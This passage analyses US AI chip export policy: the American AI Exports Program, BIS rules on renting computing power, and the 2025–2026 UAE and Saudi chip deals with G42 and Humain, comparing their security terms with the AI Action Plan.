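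With secondary tariffs, the United States would tax imports from an allied country because of what that country sells to China. The tariffs would also hurt exporters that have no part in those sales. This is partly intended, since those exporters can then press their government to change its policy.

Both penalties concern what an ally sells, so a country could copy every American control and still guard its imported chips badly. BIS partly addressed this in the November rule by promising to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its new limits on renting out computing power. It will consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. It may also blacklist the foreign companies and people involved. Because BIS has promised only to consider these steps, a government that does little to police its data centers can't know which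 penalties it would face.

Emily Kilcrease of CNAS doubted the value of more threats. She wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments on the plan, that allies already know Washington can apply its controls abroad, and that such controls are the hardest to enforce and the easiest to get around. She preferred "economic security agreements", in which a country would tighten its own controls in return for benefits such as faster licensing.

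Commerce's exports program now offers faster licensing to the American consortium but requires nothing of the buyer's government. Under Kilcrease's approach, Indonesia would get quicker approvals in exchange for steps such as checking who owns its data centers.

Her colleague Geoff Gertz said the United States had a credibility problem because allies were unsure of its chip strategy after the administration reversed itself on selling H20s to China. The later decision to license the stronger H200 must have made it harder to ask Dutch or Japanese companies to give up Chinese customers.

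### The first 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Commerce had intended to check each one for completeness within 14 business days and decide on it within another 60 days. A decision on a proposal filed on the last day would have been due around September 20.

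The department named the first 33 consortia on November 16. By then it was calling the program the American SI Exports Program, because an executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage. Nineteen companies lead the 33 groups, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to the news agency IANS in *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The remaining applicants may still be selected, since the call lets rejected groups revise and resubmit their proposals.

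Some of these packages may raise few questions about chips abroad. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*, Salesforce's package runs on its own cloud system and offers AI agents that use its models and those of other developers. A foreign ministry that subscribes to such a service might never own a chip, but the package goes through the same review as one from a consortium that would build the ministry a data center and leave thousands of chips in the country.

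Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS announced its November rule on the same Monday. One part of the Commerce Department thus began promoting American AI packages worldwide as another made it harder to ship chips to five countries. The two policies are compatible if the government checks buyers during license review. But the promotion side is also asking BIS to review its favored applications first, and BIS was already struggling with its existing checks.

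A second route, for "on-demand" consortia, opened on November 30. These consortia form around a particular deal and need to supply only the layers it requires, so a sale of servers alone might include no cybersecurity layer unless Commerce insists on one. But an on-demand deal has an identified buyer, so Commerce could ask who will run the data center, who will rent from it and how its owner will protect the chips. It can't ask this about a package offered to buyers in general.

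### Would these deals happen anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil made the fullest case against the program's design before the June deadline, in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They feared that the program would mostly be credited with sales American companies would have made anyway. The first project that officials marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally that already buys from American suppliers.

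They blamed the vagueness of the call, which names no priority countries and explains its four criteria in fewer than 70 words. They wanted Commerce to concentrate on large countries that might otherwise choose Chinese technology, and to make each company identify the obstacle holding up its deal. They also proposed making federal support conditional on customer verification, cybersecurity requirements and measures against chip smuggling.

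These proposals depend on each other. A company that needs a federal loan guarantee to build in a riskier market has a reason to accept a security condition, and to get its customer to accept it too. But if a company can close a sale in Seoul without help, it loses little by refusing, so the condition changes nothing. The program can therefore do less for security as more of its support goes to easy deals.

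The countries where support matters most are also the most wary of American control. Winter-Levy and Tawil cite France, where the government put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud and then, after years of argument over possible American access, switched to a French supplier. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS warned in 2025 that talk of American "dominance" would increase such fears. A buyer worried about dependence on Washington may see an American audit of its data center as another reason to choose a non-American supplier.

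A partner country that wants the most advanced AI systems has few alternatives to American suppliers. Winter-Levy and Tawil note that a shortage of chips keeps China from offering complete systems as advanced as the American ones, though it can make up for some of that with state backing and wider infrastructure deals. The United States therefore has the most bargaining power over the large, advanced data centers where theft or diversion would do the most damage, and less over a modest hospital system that a Chinese supplier could also build.

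## How the Gulf deals compare

The campus under construction in Abu Dhabi is meant to be the largest AI data center site outside the United States. President Trump unveiled it on May 15, 2025, during a Gulf tour that also produced AI deals with Saudi Arabia. The White House published the AI Action Plan two months later, so the deals could not have been based on it. But most of the export licenses came after the plan, so they are a better test of whether the government applied its security ideas to actual buyers.

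### The May 2025 announcements

The buyer in the UAE is G42, an AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser. G42 is to build a 10-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of data centers, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that the campus centers on Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will use Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips.

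The Commerce release describes G42 as running the campus with "several US companies" as operating partners, but it also quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American companies will operate the data centers". The release reserves the computing power for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers", but doesn't specify who approves them.

In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, the White House told Reuters (*UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*). It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. Reuters' sources said the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a figure that neither the White House nor Commerce mentioned.

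The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* refers to "robust US security standards" but, like the plan, doesn't define them. The two governments were to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor progress.

The Saudi buyer is Humain, which launched in May 2025 with backing from the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and Elon Musk's xAI among its partners. Humain announced its largest chip plans in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. It said it wanted to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with the company.

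### Licenses and deliveries

American companies got their licenses first. Under the Biden administration, Microsoft had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the UAE. In September 2025 it got approval for the equivalent of 60,400 more, under what Microsoft called "updated and stringent technology safeguards". The number of new chips is much smaller than 60,400 because they are GB300s, each equivalent to several A100s.

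G42 was still waiting for a license in October. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that the latest licenses covered only American companies such as Oracle, and that Washington had granted them after the UAE agreed to reciprocal investments. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst, suggested that the administration was simply short of "bandwidth", and thought the Saudi deals were "stalling even more". In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), a Microsoft executive said G42 might be among the next to get a license.

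On November 19, 2025, Commerce authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Each company's limit was 7% of the annual figure Reuters' sources had given for the UAE, and about 6% of what Humain had said earlier that day it planned to buy.

Deliveries took longer. The UAE's ambassador to the US, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed the first batch of Nvidia chips in May 2026, a year after the deal, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy expected the first 500 megawatts of the campus to come online in 2026. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE as expected that year.

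In Saudi Arabia, AMD systems were serving Humain customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. In October Humain announced an expansion with Nvidia of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 megawatts of this is for an American customer that Humain did not name. So an American company will use much of the capacity that Humain will own.

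Hancock asked two analysts what Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia would mean for these plans. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank, thought the deals would survive because they are based on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its contracts, but with fewer splashy announcements and more attention to end-use checks.

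### License-free chips for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS changed the terms for the UAE. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced chips bound for the country still need a license, unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud company Core42
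- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved company may buy.

G42 and Core42 have this status only until April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule doesn't define the phrase. It could mean registering a company in Delaware, which might be a formality, or selling a majority to American investors, which would change who controls the chips.

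The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) reasons for the change were partly military. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for American security interests, and its commitment to preventing diversion. The rule adds that BIS has an export control officer in the country, which is relevant because the plan's main concern was countries without one.

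But the change also means BIS can't use a license to impose security conditions on G42, which no longer needs one. The rule does not require G42 to verify the location of its chips, protect model weights or report on its customers. Conditions on the chips it bought under the 2025 license presumably still apply, and the two governments may have privately agreed on others. The general bans on certain uses and users also remain in force.

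Humain did not get the same treatment. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if Washington offers similar terms to other Gulf countries. It also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress on July 14 that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Framework. Country-specific terms may therefore matter more than they would have under a general rule.

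### What is public and what is secret

Commerce made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. It did not publish the requirements, which may not have been final, since the statement describes BIS as still "engaging with the companies" about them. However, G42 said in a company press release, AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, that its security system already had approval under Commerce and BIS guidelines.

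Most of the public detail comes from G42 itself. Its "Regulated Technology Environment" includes access controls, staff screening and continuous monitoring, and draws on the same NIST catalog of security controls that Commerce later used in its exports program. According to Semafor, G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work in the data centers. It keeps the computers physically separate from systems such as cameras and cooling, which an attacker might otherwise use to get in. It also watches for jumps in computing use that could mean a customer is training a very large model.

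In February 2026, G42 announced that it would add a way to verify where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are doing. This is the closest either deal comes to the plan's location verification. It is also more ambitious than a ping, because G42 wants to track work on its clusters down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes.

The tracking is voluntary, however. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a House committee that it was a pilot "on a voluntary basis" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). In its announcement, G42 stated only its "intent" to build the system. The embassy now describes token tracking in the present tense but still calls the system a pilot. Neither the embassy nor G42 explains what happens when a check fails. According to the embassy, an older agreement, part of G42's 2024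 partnership with Microsoft, does set binding standards on cybersecurity and export controls.

The Saudi column below relies on Commerce's statement of November 2025.

| Subject | The plan | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | "Explore" the use of location features | Voluntary G42 pilot | No details |
| End-user screening | More end-use checks possible in high-risk countries | Promise of stronger customer checks; list of approved users | No details |
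| Remote access | Nothing | Promise to reserve computing power for American and approved cloud providers | No details |
| Model weights | Nothing for foreign buyers | No specific public requirement | No details |
| Public terms | Public text, undefined security standards | Public 2026 rule, secret license conditions | Secret license conditions |

The UAE promised more on customer checks and remote access in May 2025 than the administration asked of anyone in the plan two months later. Outsiders can't tell whether the 2025 licenses required location checks, but licenses without them wouldn't have contradicted the plan.

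The secrecy is partly justified, because publishing a data center's exact defenses could help an attacker and license terms can reveal business plans. But Commerce could name the subjects its conditions cover without disclosing how the conditions work, as it did in its later agreement with Qatar.

### Tying the Gulf to American technology

Supporters think the deals will keep the Gulf from building its AI on Chinese technology. Soliman called Microsoft's licenses "a shift from blanket restriction to managed diffusion" in The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025). *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo from his think tank, the Middle East Institute, presents the November approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" and a precedent for later licenses. Soliman has also argued that a Gulf AI industry aligned with American firms would help the United States outdo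 China in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

The plan's full-stack export packages are meant to compete with Huawei. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS recalled that Huawei often won 4G and 5G contracts by bundling equipment with financing and support, and he saw the packages as a sign that Washington had learned from this. In the Gulf deals, American companies similarly supply chips, cloud services and models together.

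G42 has given some evidence of its loyalty. Semafor reports that G42 cut business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023 and built its UAE data centers using only hardware made in Western countries. Al Otaiba said the UAE is "not hedging."

G42, the UAE's main AI company, broke with its Chinese partners a year and a half before the deal, when access to American chips was tighter and members of Congress were scrutinizing its China ties. The threat of losing access seems to explain at least part of the break, which supporters credit to generous sales. G42's decision also doesn't bind other buyers in the Gulf.

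### Diversion and Chinese access

Doubts about G42 predate the Trump deals. *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership EXPLAINED* (July 2024), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that Microsoft's $1.5 billion partnership with G42 could open a "backdoor" through which American technology would reach China's surveillance state and military research. Two Republican committee chairmen asked the Biden administration for a classified briefing.

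The July 2026 rule revived the worry in a different form. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, reported critics' fear that G42's computing power could be rented to Beijing. The approved list may not prevent this. It covers every "end user" of the chips, but BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export, so a rental customer probably doesn't count as an end user.

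G42 and the administration have answered that the tracking system would expose such customers. Helberg said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about who uses G42's clusters. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the rule "inaccurate", and the company argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

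A voluntary pilot does little to address concerns about a company's future behavior, because the company can end the pilot. BIS's November 2026 rule on renting to Chinese companies addresses them better. Approval on the UAE list does not override BIS's rules on end uses and end users, so the new limits should apply to G42 too, at least for rentals above the rule's threshold.

### Model weights and computing power abroad

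Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to offer OpenAI's models, so copies of the models' weights are presumably already there. The embassy says the partnership sets a global benchmark for "securing AI models". The G42 measures that Semafor described, such as encryption and separating computers from other systems, would make theft harder. But no public document sets a minimum level of protection for weights in the UAE or requires thefts to be reported.

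Another worry is that sending chips to the Gulf leaves fewer for American data centers. Trump seemed to share this worry. The Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) noted that Commerce had approved the sale even though he had said such chips would not leave the United States.

The administration's answer is the UAE's promise to match its own data centers with investment in American ones. In July 2026, BIS said the UAE had reaffirmed that promise. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, said in a 2025 interview that the embassy quotes that he didn't see how the United States could win the AI race without partners that have capital and energy and "reinvest dollar for dollar" in American construction. Cisco has a stake in the Gulf deals because it is a partner of Humain.

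Matching investment in American data centers solves only part of the problem. Emirati money can pay for buildings and power plants in Texas, but when Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone, building a second data center doesn't increase the supply. The May 2025 statements also give no schedule, so the campus in Abu Dhabi could fill up with chips before its American counterpart does.

### The MGX sentence

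In the July rule, BIS also said it would "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with Trump's family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attacked the decision and called on Lutnick to testify about the rule and its risks to national security.

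In its press release, BIS defends the UAE's new status on military and commercial grounds but does not mention MGX. Although BIS can still turn down license applications, the sentence gives MGX a public promise of favorable treatment without naming any security measures that earned it.

### Did the plan make the Gulf approach general?

On the day the plan came out, Janet Egan of CNAS wrote that the Gulf deals and the end of the Diffusion Framework had "foreshadowed" a shift from restricting American AI to promoting it abroad, and that the plan "codifies this strategy". On this reading, the exports program offers other countries what the UAE and Saudi Arabia got by negotiation.

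The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal put more weight on the plan's restrictions. In *What the US AI Action Plan Means for Export Controls* (2025), it cited the proposals on location tracking, chipmaking parts, intelligence work and pressure on allies as evidence that the administration was not retreating from security. It expected that buyers would have to meet American standards of "security by design". The firm sells help with that kind of compliance, but it described the plan's proposals accurately.

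The UAE's experience up to July 2026 fits Egan's reading better. American companies got licenses first, then G42 did, and then G42 no longer needed them, while its location tracking remained voluntary. The November 2026 limits on renting chips to Chinese companies moved in the direction Alvarez & Marsal had expected, although the plan had not asked for them. The next fixed date is April 6, 2027, when G42 and Core42 lose their license-free access unless they become American or BIS approves them again. If they reapply, BIS could make the voluntary tracking a condition of approval.
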